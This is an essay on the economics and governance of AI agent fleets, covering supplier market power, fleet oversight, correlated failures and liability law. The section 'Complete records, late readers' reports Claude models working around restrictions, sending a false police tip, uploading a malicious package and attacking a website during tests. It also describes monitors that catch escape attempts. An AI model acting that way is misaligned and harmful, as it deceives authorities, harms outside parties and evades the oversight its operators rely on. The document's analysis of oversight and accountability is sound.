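Customers might also stay with a market leader out of habit. In *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics*, Kim, Salemi and colleagues (2026) simulated ten users who came to prefer whichever models had answered their questions correctly. When DeepSeek V3.2 entered a market in which the leader had 52% of the questions, it won 12%, and the leader's share rose to 58%. The researchers take this as a sign that concentrated markets are hard to enter. But DeepSeek won almost as much as the roughly 13% share its test scores implied.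 A stronger model won 36% in a less concentrated market, but because both the entrant and the market were different, we can't tell which explains the larger share.

### The supplier's hold over its customers

In November 2026 Anthropic cut the price of its leading model by 20%, from $10 and $50 per million tokens to $8 and $40 (Franzen 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*). A customer with a $10 million yearly bill saved $2 million without negotiating, but the supplier sets the price and could just as easily raise it again.

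The way a supplier charges can matter as much as the price. According to the newsletter *Factory routes coding agents, Cognition ships Devin Desktop*, GitHub moved 4.7 million Copilot users to credits based on the tokens they use, and many developers objected. Under a flat subscription, someone who runs agents all night pays the same as someone who asks two questions a week. Under credits, the bill grows with use, so the change is most expensive for people who run many agents.

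Suppliers usually also limit how much a customer can use in a given time. Suppose the limit is 10 million tokens a minute and each agent needs 50,000. The limit won't affect a deployer with 100 agents, but one with 400 can run them only at half speed unless the supplier agrees to raise it.

Some limits depend on who the customer is. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable has safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and anyone can use it. Organisations have to apply to Anthropic for Mythos. This restriction has a sensible safety reason, but a security firm that Anthropic turns down has to compete with one it accepts. Any customer who pays double can get answers up to two and a half times as fast.

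A supplier can also change which model does the work. According to Anthropic's *Working with Claude Fable 5 in Claude Cowork*, when its filters flag possible misuse, another model, Opus 4.8, takes over for the rest of the conversation. Anthropic tells the user about the switch and acknowledges that the filters sometimes flag harmless requests. This is a nuisance for one person, but in a fleet of 4,000 agents, some would finish their tasks on a model that the deployer had perhaps never tested.

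A firm that rents AI agents can also lose access to them altogether, and the supplier may have no choice in the matter. In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely Orosz describes meeting Jarred Sumner, who had used Fable to rewrite a programming tool called Bun. By the time they met, Fable was unavailable because the US government had imposed export controls. Sumner had already finished his rewrite, but a firm that relied on Fable to run its claims department would have had its work disrupted.

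Finally, a supplier may not rent out its best model. Axios (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, reported that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff are debating whether to keep future ones for internal use only. The staff worry mainly about safety, since these models have been hard to contain or control in tests. Keeping them back would also change competition. If a firm rents agents to write tax software and its supplier decides to sell tax software too, the supplier can use better agents than the firm can rent, and pays only the cost of running them. Raschka's three-month gap compares open-weight models with public ones, so the gap to these internal models must be wider.

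However, customers of software suppliers can leave far more easily than a carrier with 500 trucks can. Some already use routers, programs that send each request to whichever model suits it. The company Factory claims that its router cuts the cost of running models by up to 25%. A firm that already spreads its work across models loses little if one supplier raises prices. But a model good enough for routine requests may not be good enough to settle insurance claims unsupervised. Deployers that trust their agents to do more alone have to repeat more testing before they can switch.

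### Whose agent may enter the shop?

An agent also needs access to the shops, banks and booking systems it works with. Their owners control that access, and many would rather have customers use the owners' own agents. A shop's agent can steer people towards the products with the highest margins, while one that serves the customer might tell them that a kettle is $8 cheaper elsewhere. Sharp and colleagues point out that widely available consumer agents could compare prices and expose deceptive offers, but only if shops give them access.

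Amazon tried to keep one AI agent out of its online store. The agent is the assistant in Comet, a browser made by the AI company Perplexity, and it can shop on a user's behalf. It takes screenshots of the page, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions. *Tool or Intruder* (2026), a summary of the case by the law firm Ropes & Gray, reports that Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products could not use the store. Perplexity declined to label the assistant's traffic in a way that would have let Amazon block it. Amazon sued in November 2025 under federal and California anti-hacking laws, and in March 2026 a court ordered Perplexity to stop.

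An appeals court threw that order out on 4 August 2026. The hacking laws apply to a person who accesses a computer without authorisation. The judges reasoned that the assistant is a tool and that it is the shopper who accesses Amazon, because the shopper's own browser contacts Amazon's servers and Perplexity's servers never do. Rijo (2026) reports in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that the judges sent the case back to the lower court. On 10 September the appeals court rejected another attempt by Amazon to block the assistant, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The assistant could therefore keep shopping on Amazon while the case continued.

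The victory is narrow. The judges wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." A court might rule differently on an agent that runs on its supplier's computers and contacts Amazon directly, and a fleet of agents with no shopper at the keyboard would probably work that way. Amazon can also still use its terms of service and technical blocks. Ropes & Gray point to an earlier case in which LinkedIn failed to use the hacking law to stop a company called hiQ from collecting data from its site. A court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent ban.

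If shops can't exclude outside agents, some of their power passes to the companies that make those agents. Perplexity's assistant serves the shopper, but Perplexity decides how it chooses between two kettles. If 50 million people used one company's assistant, every shop would want to be on good terms with that company.

Gatekeepers can shape a market even when they admit everyone. In the simulated job market, Chiu and colleagues changed whether agents could see the previous round's winning prices. Although the platform set no prices, agents who could see them undercut each other, and the average winning bid fell from 71% of the client's budget to 61%.

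### What each remedy would fix

Competition policy has several tools that might loosen these holds. Each one acts on a different part of the problem.

| Remedy | What it would weaken | What it would leave in place |
|---|---|---|
| Interoperability | A platform's power to exclude agents; the cost of connecting a new model to old tools | The supplier's control of the model |
| Portability | The loss of records and reputation on leaving | The need to test a new model |
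| Merger control | A leader's ability to buy its rivals | Growth by winning customers |
| Open weights | Price rises, unwanted updates and cut-off | Dependence on chips and on future releases |
| Public compute | A shortage of money for computing | Dependence on chip and model makers |

Interoperability means that products from different companies can work together. Google and Anthropic have published standards that let agents communicate with tools or with one another. If every tool accepted every model, a supplier that raised its prices would soon lose customers. But everyone could also switch to the best model in the same week. Prices would then stay low, but most of a country's agents would run on one company's software. Interoperability is therefore a better remedy for market power than for concentrated control.

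Portability would let a deployer take its agents' records, instructions and reputations to another service. In the simulation, the newcomer had to ask for little more than half the established agent's price because nobody knew its work. Without portability, even a good agent is unknown again on every new platform, so its deployer has a strong reason to stay on the old one. Portability would weaken platforms, but it might strengthen the agents that already lead, because they could bring their reputations with them.

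The OECD has found that large companies often buy young AI firms, so merger control has the clearest use here. It could also stop a model supplier from buying a platform that its customers need. It cannot stop a supplier from growing by winning customers or from building its own platform.

Open weights weaken the supplier's hold most directly, because nobody can raise the price of a model that a firm has already downloaded, or switch it off. That also means nobody can switch off a criminal's copy. A government that wants this remedy also needs developers to keep publishing weights. If they stopped, the three-month gap would grow.

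Public compute means a government pays for computing power and shares it out. A billion dollars would cover more than 8,000 AI bills the size of GitHub's, so it could help many people use agents. But it could hardly create a rival to the leading suppliers, because it is about 0.15% of what the five largest American technology companies are forecast to spend on capital investment in 2026. If the government spent the money on renting the leading models, those suppliers would gain customers. Sharp and colleagues similarly warn about guaranteeing everyone access through a single provider.

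None of these remedies would make a supplier rent out its best model. A rule requiring this could force the release of a model that its makers can't control.

None of them limits how many agents one organisation can run, either. Chiu and colleagues suggest that platforms could cap the number of jobs an agent takes at once, which would leave more work for the others. But the owner of a successful agent could get around the cap by registering 400 copies under different names, so the platform would have to identify owners and apply the cap to them.

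## Can one operator oversee thousands of agents?

A firm that runs 10,000 agents can't have people watch them all. If each agent takes 200 actions a day, such as sending an email or approving a payment, the fleet takes 2 million. At ten minutes per check, the firm would need nearly 42,000 reviewers working eight-hour shifts every day, more than four per agent. If people checked only 0.1% of the actions, or 2,000 a day, the firm would need about 42 reviewers. Each would cover about 240 agents, and no one would check the other 99.9% of actions.

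Oversight of a large fleet therefore depends mostly on how the firm picks the 0.1%. It can sample actions at random, have software flag the suspicious ones, or write rules that make an agent stop and ask.

### Choosing what people see

Random sampling finds common faults quickly but misses most rare ones. If agents get 1% of their actions wrong, a sample of 2,000 will contain about 20 mistakes on the first day. But if one action in 100,000 does serious harm, a fleet taking 2 million actions a day will take 20 seriously harmful ones, and a daily sample of 2,000 would catch one about every 50 days. Even if a sample contains no mistakes, the true error rate could, by a statistical rule of thumb, still be as high as 3 in 2,000, which would mean 3,000 mistakes a day across the fleet.

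An automated monitor, often another AI model, can read everything. If it flags 95% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones, it sends people 19 harmful actions and about 2,000 harmless ones each day, so roughly one flag in a hundred is real. After clearing a hundred false alarms, reviewers may well clear a real one by mistake. If the monitor wrongly flagged 1% of harmless actions, the firm would need over 400 shifts to check each day's flags. In both cases, the monitor misses one harmful action a day.

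Escalation rules can prevent harm as well as detect it. For example, a firm might require a person's approval for any payment above $10,000. But such rules only cover situations that somebody foresaw or that the agent can recognise as doubtful. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that the company's remote staff do not watch its taxis continuously and respond only when a car requests help. A car won't request help with a problem it doesn't detect. In April 2026, some of the taxis drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix because the software didn't recognise the closures, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) from NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator.

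People still have to decide what counts as harm and whether one strange case justifies stopping 10,000 agents, because none of these methods can. A fleet twice the size doesn't necessarily require twice as many of these decisions.

### How many vehicles per person?

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote staff on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one person for every 43 cars. Keeping 70 people on duty around the clock provides 11,760 staff hours a week. The cars gave more than 400,000 rides a week, so the staff had less than two minutes for each ride. Some of the 70 also deal with crashes and emergency services, which leaves less time for ordinary requests.

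Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles but have since loosened the rule, according to a post shared by Human Progress (2026). That ratio may not be comparable to one operator for every 43 vehicles, because watching three cars is a different job from responding to queries from 43.

A ratio of staff to vehicles also means little unless we know how often the vehicles need help. For *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven American companies, including Waymo, Tesla and Aurora, for this figure, and all seven refused to give it. In *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) said only that the frequency "varies". Markey had also asked for any policy on the ratio, and Aurora listed the topics its policies cover without giving a number. No federal standards govern this remote work. Aurora's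 remote staff work 12-hour shifts, while those at May Mobility, a smaller company, get a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked.

The companies told Markey that their vehicles will ignore dangerous advice. Markey's office doubts this because federal investigators found that a Waymo car passed a stopped school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. More staff would not have prevented that mistake.

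### One failure a day, or a thousand at once

Suppose a firm has 1,000 agents, and each fails on 0.1% of days. If they fail independently, the firm can expect one failure a day. If instead a shared fault stops all of them on 0.1% of days, the average is still one a day, but the firm has to deal with 1,000 failures at once, on about one day in 1,000.

| | Independent failures | Shared fault |
|---|---|---|
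| Average failures per day | 1 | 1 |
| Days with no failures | 37% | 99.9% |
| Days with ten or more failures | About 1 in 9 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Failures on a bad day | A handful | 1,000 |

A repair team that can handle ten failures a day would almost never fall behind in the first case. In the second, it would wait nearly three years on average and then face 1,000 failures at once. A good record is also less reassuring in the second case, because a fleet with the shared fault has a 48% chance of going two years without a failure.

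Most real fleets fall somewhere in between. If n agents each fail with probability p on a given day, and ρ is the correlation between any two agents' failures, the variance of the daily total is

np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

With 1,000 agents, a correlation of only 0.01 between failures makes the variance in the number of failures 11 times as large as it would be if failures were independent. Testing agents one at a time would not reveal this, because the correlation doesn't change any one agent's failure rate.

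### When every car needs help

Staffing ratios usually assume that vehicles ask for help at different times. Suppose 3,000 cars each ask once every two hours, and each answer takes two minutes. With 70 remote staff, an average of 50 are busy at any time, and most cars get a quick answer. But if 1,000 cars ask in the same minute, the last one waits nearly half an hour.

Something like this happened in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when nearly a third of the city lost power. Waymo's cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a person. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The company's account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025), attributes the gridlock mainly to the size of the outage. In an update quoted by Stanford CIS, a research centre on technology law, Waymo acknowledged that a spike in confirmation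 requests had created a backlog and delayed some responses.

Some of the stalled cars also blocked one another. Stanford CIS points out that staff may have to free such cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the system treats each one as a separate case.

San Francisco's emergency services had trouble reaching Waymo. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that a 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold on the company's hotline for first responders. Dispatchers called the hotline 31 times in all, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. In a filing to the state regulator, the city counted three events in which driverless cars directly affected the fire department's response, and warned that its records were incomplete.

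Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He called the incident an "operational management failure", because Waymo could not help so many cars at once and should have suspended service sooner. Human taxi drivers would have handled the dark junctions with varying skill, but they would not all have relied on the same 70 people for help.

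Another mass stoppage followed in China on 31 March 2026, when more than a hundred of Baidu's Apollo Go taxis froze at the same time in Wuhan, some of them on elevated roads, and trapped passengers for up to two hours (Gioino, 2026). Local police blamed a "system failure", and the cause was still under investigation the next day (Reuters, 2026). The emergency buttons in the cars failed and the hotlines were busy, so some passengers called the police, according to TechNode (2026). Other vehicles ran into the stopped taxis. Police and company staff had to get passengers out one car at a time.

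In both cities, the backup had been good enough for one stranded car. Aurora told Markey that if nobody answers a truck's request, the truck will do something safe, such as pulling off the freeway. That is sensible for one truck, but 200 trucks pulling off the same stretch of road would need enough space to do so.

### Different firms, the same mistake

Several firms can also make the same mistake because they use the same software. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that hire from the same pool of applicants. Each can rank the applicants with its own judgement or with a shared algorithm, which is more accurate than either firm alone. Both may choose the algorithm and yet hire worse people overall than if neither had used it, because the firm that picks second takes the next name on the same flawed list instead of judging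 the remaining applicants independently.

For the person being judged, shared mistakes can be worse still. If three employers each independently reject a good applicant 20% of the time, all three will reject that person 0.8% of the time. If they use identical software, the figure is 20%, or 25 times as high. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) use this kind of ratio in *Picking on the Same Person*. In their experiments, sharing training data reliably made people more likely to fail everywhere. The effects of sharing an underlying model were mixed and depended on how developers adapted it, so two deployers that rent the same model won't necessarily make the same mistakes.

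Markets have a similar weakness. Hadfield and Koh note that when AI agents shop for people, prices still reflect what people want if there are many buyers and the agents' errors are independent and cancel out on average. Prices may stop doing so if most agents favour the same marketplace for no good reason.

Agents can fail together even without shared software. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index fell by almost 1,000 points and recovered most of the loss within half an hour. The American market regulators' *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* traces the crash to an investor's program for selling $4.1 billion of futures contracts. The program was set to make up 9% of recent trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed traders' programs bought the contracts and quickly sold them to one another, which raised the volume and made the first program sell faster.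 Then the futures exchange automatically paused trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover.

The regulators' account is incomplete, since American prosecutors later charged a British trader whose fake orders, they said, had contributed to the crash. But the trading programs had different owners and makers, so counting suppliers would not have revealed the danger. The pause in trading worked partly because the exchange could impose it without any trader's agreement.

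### One update reaches every car

Waymo's school-bus recall shows how faults and repairs spread through a fleet. The cars already had a feature that made them move out of the way of buses. On 20 August 2025, Waymo began releasing software that changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. After that, a car waiting behind a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way and drove on while children might still have been crossing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) lists 3,067 recalled cars, all with the fault.

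| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Most cars have the new software |
| 22 September | First known event |
| October | Engineers identify the fault |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to send out a special fix |
| 5–17 November | All the cars receive it |

Finding the fault and deciding to fix it took more than five weeks, while the update took less than two weeks. No collisions resulted, but police issued 12 citations over about 50 days.

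Companies often limit such risks by giving new software to a few vehicles first, but that might not have helped much here. At the rate of those 12 citations, a trial with 1% of the cars would have taken more than a year to produce one citation. Citations undercount the events, since the first known event didn't lead to one, but a fault this rare is still hard to find without a large fleet.

The repair is still a strong argument for fleets. Human drivers also pass stopped school buses, and nobody can correct 3,067 of them in 12 days. In an ordinary recall, owners have to respond to a notice, and some never do, but Waymo owned every car and could see which software each one had. Its records also let engineers connect scattered events to one software release, whereas a city with 3,067 independent taxi drivers would have had to investigate each case separately.

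But a repair helps only if it works. After the Phoenix incidents, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had put some mitigations in place. On 18 May 2026, seven of its cars drove between cones into closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 cars. According to NHTSA, all the driverless cars had new software by 29 June. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered the same closure on Highway 101, and the next day another tried to pass police who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

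California's motor vehicle department barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo also stopped driverless freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the order did not apply (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The department wants proof that the system can reliably handle construction zones and emergency vehicles before lifting the ban.

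This illustrates both sides of the argument about regulators. A single order to one company took a whole fleet off California's freeways, and the company extended the pause to other states. No agency could do that with thousands of small taxi firms. But every freeway passenger lost the service at once, including those in places where nothing had gone wrong.

Stopping early can be the safest use of central control. In May 2026, Waymo recalled 3,791 taxis because they might drive into flooded roads, and it tightened its limits on driving in bad weather while engineers worked on a full repair (The Next Web, 2026, *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road*). When the Bay Area flooded on 18 November, the company suspended service there (CBS News, 2026, *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*). Five days later, it paused rides before a forecast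 storm (ABC News, 2026, *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*). Koopman thought Waymo should have done something similar in the power cut.

### Complete records, late readers

Software agents can record every action they take, but a person or another system has to read the records in time. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published in October 2026, reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to American government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders.

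The police site marked the tip as spam, and Anthropic described the overall impact of the incidents as minimal. But Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the tip took two months to come to light, a delay the police called "unacceptable". Anthropic both supplied and ran the model, so it had better access to the records than most deployers would. A firm that only rents its agents might have taken longer. Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

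Anthropic also searched for cases in which its models had reached the internet during cybersecurity tests. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports the scale of the search. At one minute per transcript, reading them all would take about 4,000 people a year. Automated review made the search possible, but most of the review took place after the harm.

The four incidents came from tests built by the same outside partner. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. One model uploaded a malicious software package, and another attacked a real company's website in four runs. Different models failed because they shared a faulty setup, so a deployer that spreads its work across several models would still be exposed to this kind of mistake.

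Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned but narrow. Each incident involved a single copy of Claude, which did not try to coordinate with other agents or hide what it had done. But the configuration error doesn't fully explain the behaviour, since Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions when researchers edited one transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a monitor that now works in real time. When it detects a model trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly getting internet access, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. This cuts the delay from weeks to seconds for the cases it recognises. However, the monitor was built for test environments, and if an agent with permission to browse submitted a false tip through an ordinary web form, that might look like normal work.

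### Inspectors inside the company

An operator that checks its own fleet also decides what to look for and how much to publish. Outside inspection should be easier when there are fewer operators. American regulators can't closely inspect 580,000 interstate trucking companies, but they could put an inspector in each of the seven companies that Markey wrote to. His letters also show the limits of voluntary requests for information.

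Two leading AI suppliers have begun to give outsiders internal access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to its employees'. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

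OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Like the company's own staff, six outside evaluators can't read millions of transcripts, but they can check whether the company's monitors work, ask why a fault took two months to find, and compare what employees know with what the company has published. That makes them more useful than six more people reading transcripts would be. Comparing them to bank examiners overstates their authority, because they lack an examiner's legal powers and have access only by agreement with the companies.

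METR and the others also inspect the suppliers of the models, and their agreements do not place inspectors at a company that uses them, such as an insurer. An insurer that runs 4,000 agents on one of these models chooses the agents' tasks and permissions and decides which 0.1% of their actions people will see. It could make serious mistakes in these choices even if the model worked as intended.

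## Who answers when an agent in a fleet does harm?

When a human truck driver causes a crash, the injured person usually sues the driver's employer. When a driverless truck causes a crash, several companies may have contributed, and the victim has to work out which of them the law holds liable, mostly under rules that courts and legislatures wrote with human drivers in mind.

Suppose a carrier leases 40 driverless trucks and uses them to haul tiles across Texas for a shipper. One night a truck reaches a lane closed for roadworks, stops and asks for help. A remote assistant, who works for the software supplier, looks at the camera images and suggests a way round. The truck pulls out in front of a car, and the crash badly injures the car's driver, Ana Ruiz, whose medical bills and lost earnings come to $4 million. Investigators also find that the supplier's latest update had made the software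 worse at recognising traffic cones, that the carrier had put off a brake repair, and that the truck's steering had responded half a second late.

### The carrier

An employer answers for harm that its workers negligently cause on the job, even if it chose and trained them well. If a human had been driving, Ruiz would need to prove only that the driver's carelessness on the job caused her injuries. Software isn't an employee, so she would probably have to show that the carrier itself was negligent. That means proving that it failed to do what a reasonable carrier would have done and that this failure caused her injuries. The late brake repair is her best evidence, but the claim fails if the truck would have hit her even with new brakes.

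Texas law does not settle who is liable for Ruiz's injuries. *S.B. No. 2807* treats the driving system as the truck's "operator" while it is engaged, but any traffic ticket goes to the company that holds the state's authorisation to run the truck. TxDMV's *SB 2807 LE Handout*, the state motor vehicle department's guide for police, instead defines the operator as whoever causes the system to engage. Under either definition, a ticket does not pay Ruiz's hospital bills. Her lawyer could argue that a company that gets the ticket should also be liable for the software's mistake, as it would be for a driver's, but a court would have to decide that.

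### The supplier and the truck maker

Under strict liability, a company that sells a defective product can be liable for the injuries the product causes without proof that the company was at fault. Ruiz still has to prove the defect. For a faulty design, Texas requires her to show that a safer and feasible alternative existed and that the defect caused her injuries.

Proving that usually takes expensive experts. Here, the supplier's previous software may be the safer alternative, because it recognised the cones. The supplier would reply that the update made the truck safer overall. If the new version prevents ten crashes for each one it causes, is it defective? Ruiz would do better to argue that the supplier could have kept the improvements without making the software worse at recognising cones, but she would need experts to prove it.

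The truck maker faces the same kind of claim over the steering. It might answer that the steering met its specification and that the software should have allowed for the delay. It might also blame whoever fitted the driving system. These arguments can all be made in good faith, and Ruiz has to pay lawyers to answer each of them.

### The remote assistant

The assistant is a person with an employer, so the old rule applies again, and the supplier pays if the assistant was negligent. Ruiz has to prove that a reasonable assistant with the same images and time would not have suggested that route.

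Driverless-vehicle companies told Senator Markey that their vehicles ignore an assistant's dangerous advice, but this doesn't help the supplier much. If the software should have rejected the advice and didn't, its failure is evidence of a defect. If relying on the assistant was reasonable, the assistant's carelessness matters more. The supplier will probably pay in either case, unless it hired the assistants through a contractor.

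The assistant may still get most of the blame in public. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the nearest human in an automated system can take the blame even when they had little control over what happened, which protects the technology and its makers.

In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable. The safety driver, who had been streaming a television show, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and got three years' probation. The driver was at fault, but so was Uber, for relying on one bored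 person to catch its software's mistakes.

In Ruiz's case, the supplier could similarly dismiss the assistant and announce that it had dealt with the problem, even though the faulty update would still be on every other truck.

### The shipper

Ruiz could also claim that the shipper was negligent in choosing this carrier. She would have to prove that a careful shipper would have spotted the danger, for example from a record of poor maintenance, and that the choice led to her injuries.

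In May 2026, the Supreme Court made this kind of claim easier to bring against freight brokers. In *Montgomery v. Caribe Transport II*, a broker had hired a carrier that regulators had cited over driver qualifications, working hours and maintenance. The broker argued that a federal law deregulating trucking blocked the victim's claim. The Court unanimously disagreed because the federal law leaves states free to regulate the safety of motor vehicles, as DLA Piper's *Supreme Court rules freight brokers can be held liable* (2026) explains. How much checking a broker must do still depends on state law.

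Shippers that hire carriers directly never had the brokers' defence. For those that use brokers, DLA Piper sees two possible risks. A shipper might fail to update its list of approved carriers, or set a timetable so tight that it encourages unsafe driving. The law firm McCarter & English thinks *Montgomery* changes nothing for shippers. Automation should weaken the argument about tight timetables, since a late load should not make the software speed, though it might still give the carrier a reason to postpone a brake repair.

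DLA Piper expects the ruling to lead brokers to favour medium-sized and large carriers that can document their safety procedures. A rule that makes companies more careful about whom they hire can therefore take work away from small carriers, including safe ones.

### Dividing the bill

Texas usually makes each defendant pay only for its own share of the blame, but a defendant that bears more than half may have to pay all the damages. Suppose a jury puts 60% of the blame on the carrier and 40% on the supplier. The carrier owes Ruiz the full $4 million, but it has no assets beyond the $750,000 of insurance that federal law requires of most carriers of ordinary freight. The supplier pays its 40%, or $1.6 million. Ruiz collects $2.35 million, which is $1.65 million less than the full damages.

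If the jury had reversed the percentages, Ruiz could have collected the full $4 million from the supplier. How much she gets depends less on how badly the companies behaved than on whether the jury assigns more than half of the blame to the company that can pay.

### Firms too poor to pay

The economist Steven Shavell analysed what happens when a firm can't pay for the harm it does in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). If a firm has a 1% chance of causing $10 million of harm in a year, the expected harm is $100,000. But if the firm has only $750,000 to lose, its own expected loss is $7,500, and its victims bear the other $92,500.

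The firm therefore has too little reason to be careful. Suppose better sensors would cost it $40,000 a year and prevent $50,000 of expected harm by halving the risk. The sensors are worth buying, but whether the firm buys them depends on how much it has to lose and on the liability rule.

| What the firm can lose | Its expected payment without the sensors | What the sensors save it under strict liability | What they save it under negligence |
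|---|---|---|---|
| $750,000 | $7,500 | $3,750 | $7,500 |
| $5 million | $50,000 | $25,000 | $50,000 |
| $10 million | $100,000 | $50,000 | $100,000 |

Under strict liability, the firm still pays for the crashes that the sensors don't prevent, so it buys the sensors only if it has more than $8 million to lose. Under negligence, if courts treat the sensors as reasonable care, a firm that has them pays no damages, and the threshold drops to $4 million. But the victims of the remaining crashes then get no compensation. The poorest firm doesn't buy the sensors under either rule.

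A rich owner can also shield their wealth from victims' claims by dividing a fleet among many small companies. In the New York case *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a pedestrian run down by a taxi sued a man who, he alleged, ran a fleet through ten companies, each with two taxis and the minimum insurance. The state's highest court held that this was not enough to make the owner personally liable. One organisation could similarly direct 1,000 driverless trucks owned by 500 small companies.

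### Firms rich enough to fight

It helps Ruiz to have a large operator among the defendants because it can pay damages, but it also knows far more about the crash than she does. Texas requires every driverless truck to carry a recorder. The recorder might show what this truck did, but it won't show that trucks in Arizona had made the same mistake a dozen times. The supplier has those records, and American courts can order it to hand them over, but Ruiz needs to know what to ask for and has to pay experts to read the records.

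The supplier may also pay to keep the case out of court. Suppose Ruiz has an even chance of winning $4 million, so her claim is worth $2 million before legal costs. Thirty other people have similar claims, and a public victory would add $200,000 to the value of each, or $6 million in all. A trial would cost the supplier $5 million on average, half of the combined $10 million. It could therefore offer Ruiz $4.5 million to settle and keep quiet. She would be sensible to accept, and the other thirty would learn nothing from her case. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of her death.

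Companies that are often in court also have a reason to care about the rules themselves, as the legal scholar Marc Galanter argued in 1974. The precedent will affect the supplier for years, while Ruiz only wants compensation once. The supplier can also lobby legislators and send comments to regulators, which few accident victims do.

The companies don't always get their way. Covington's *California’s new AV rules open door to heavy-duty deployment* (2026) reports that some commenters objected that the broad safety case California planned to require went further than the industry's own definition. The state kept the requirement. Its rules also address some of the problems Ruiz faces in Texas. Manufacturers must show that they can pay court judgments, through insurance or otherwise, and must report collisions and system failures. When police see a driverless vehicle break a traffic law, they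 can send a notice to its manufacturer, which has 72 hours to respond.

California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) adds qualification and training standards for remote staff, which would help a Californian court judge whether a remote assistant had been careless. The rules also require 500,000 test miles in each of two phases before a company can deploy heavy trucks. This adds another fixed cost, which is one more reason to expect few suppliers.

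### If the truck had been in Europe

A new European law will make Ruiz's kind of claim easier. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains that the law covers products that enter the market after 8 December 2026. Software and AI count as products, and the victim doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless. Ruiz would still have to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. But a court could order the supplier to present its evidence in an understandable form. If the technology made proof excessively difficult, the court could presume that the product was defective, that the defect caused the harm, or both.

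The directive also limits some of the ways companies can avoid paying. A company can't use a contract to exclude its liability, and a missing security update can count as a defect, as Reed Smith notes elsewhere. If a product is made outside the EU, there must always be a company in the EU that the victim can claim against, according to EUbusiness.

The supplier might still escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the fault with the scientific knowledge available when it released the product. Ruiz would answer that a test with traffic cones would have found it. Countries can restrict this defence, and Finland does not allow it. By August 2026, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished putting the directive into national law, so for a while the protection may depend on where the crash happens.

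The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) also allows claims on other grounds under national law. Germany, for example, makes the keeper of a vehicle pay for injuries without proof of fault, up to a limit. Ruiz could claim from the carrier there without arguing about software.

### An agent that exceeds its instructions

Software agents can do harm without physically injuring anyone. Suppose the same carrier tells an agent to "fill the trucks next week". The agent accepts 60 loads for 40 trucks, and 20 customers miss their deliveries. This case is fairly easy because the law of agency, which deals with people who act on behalf of others, binds an employer to deals that an agent had, or appeared to have, authority to make. The carrier connected the agent to its booking system, so customers could reasonably assume that it was allowed to accept loads.

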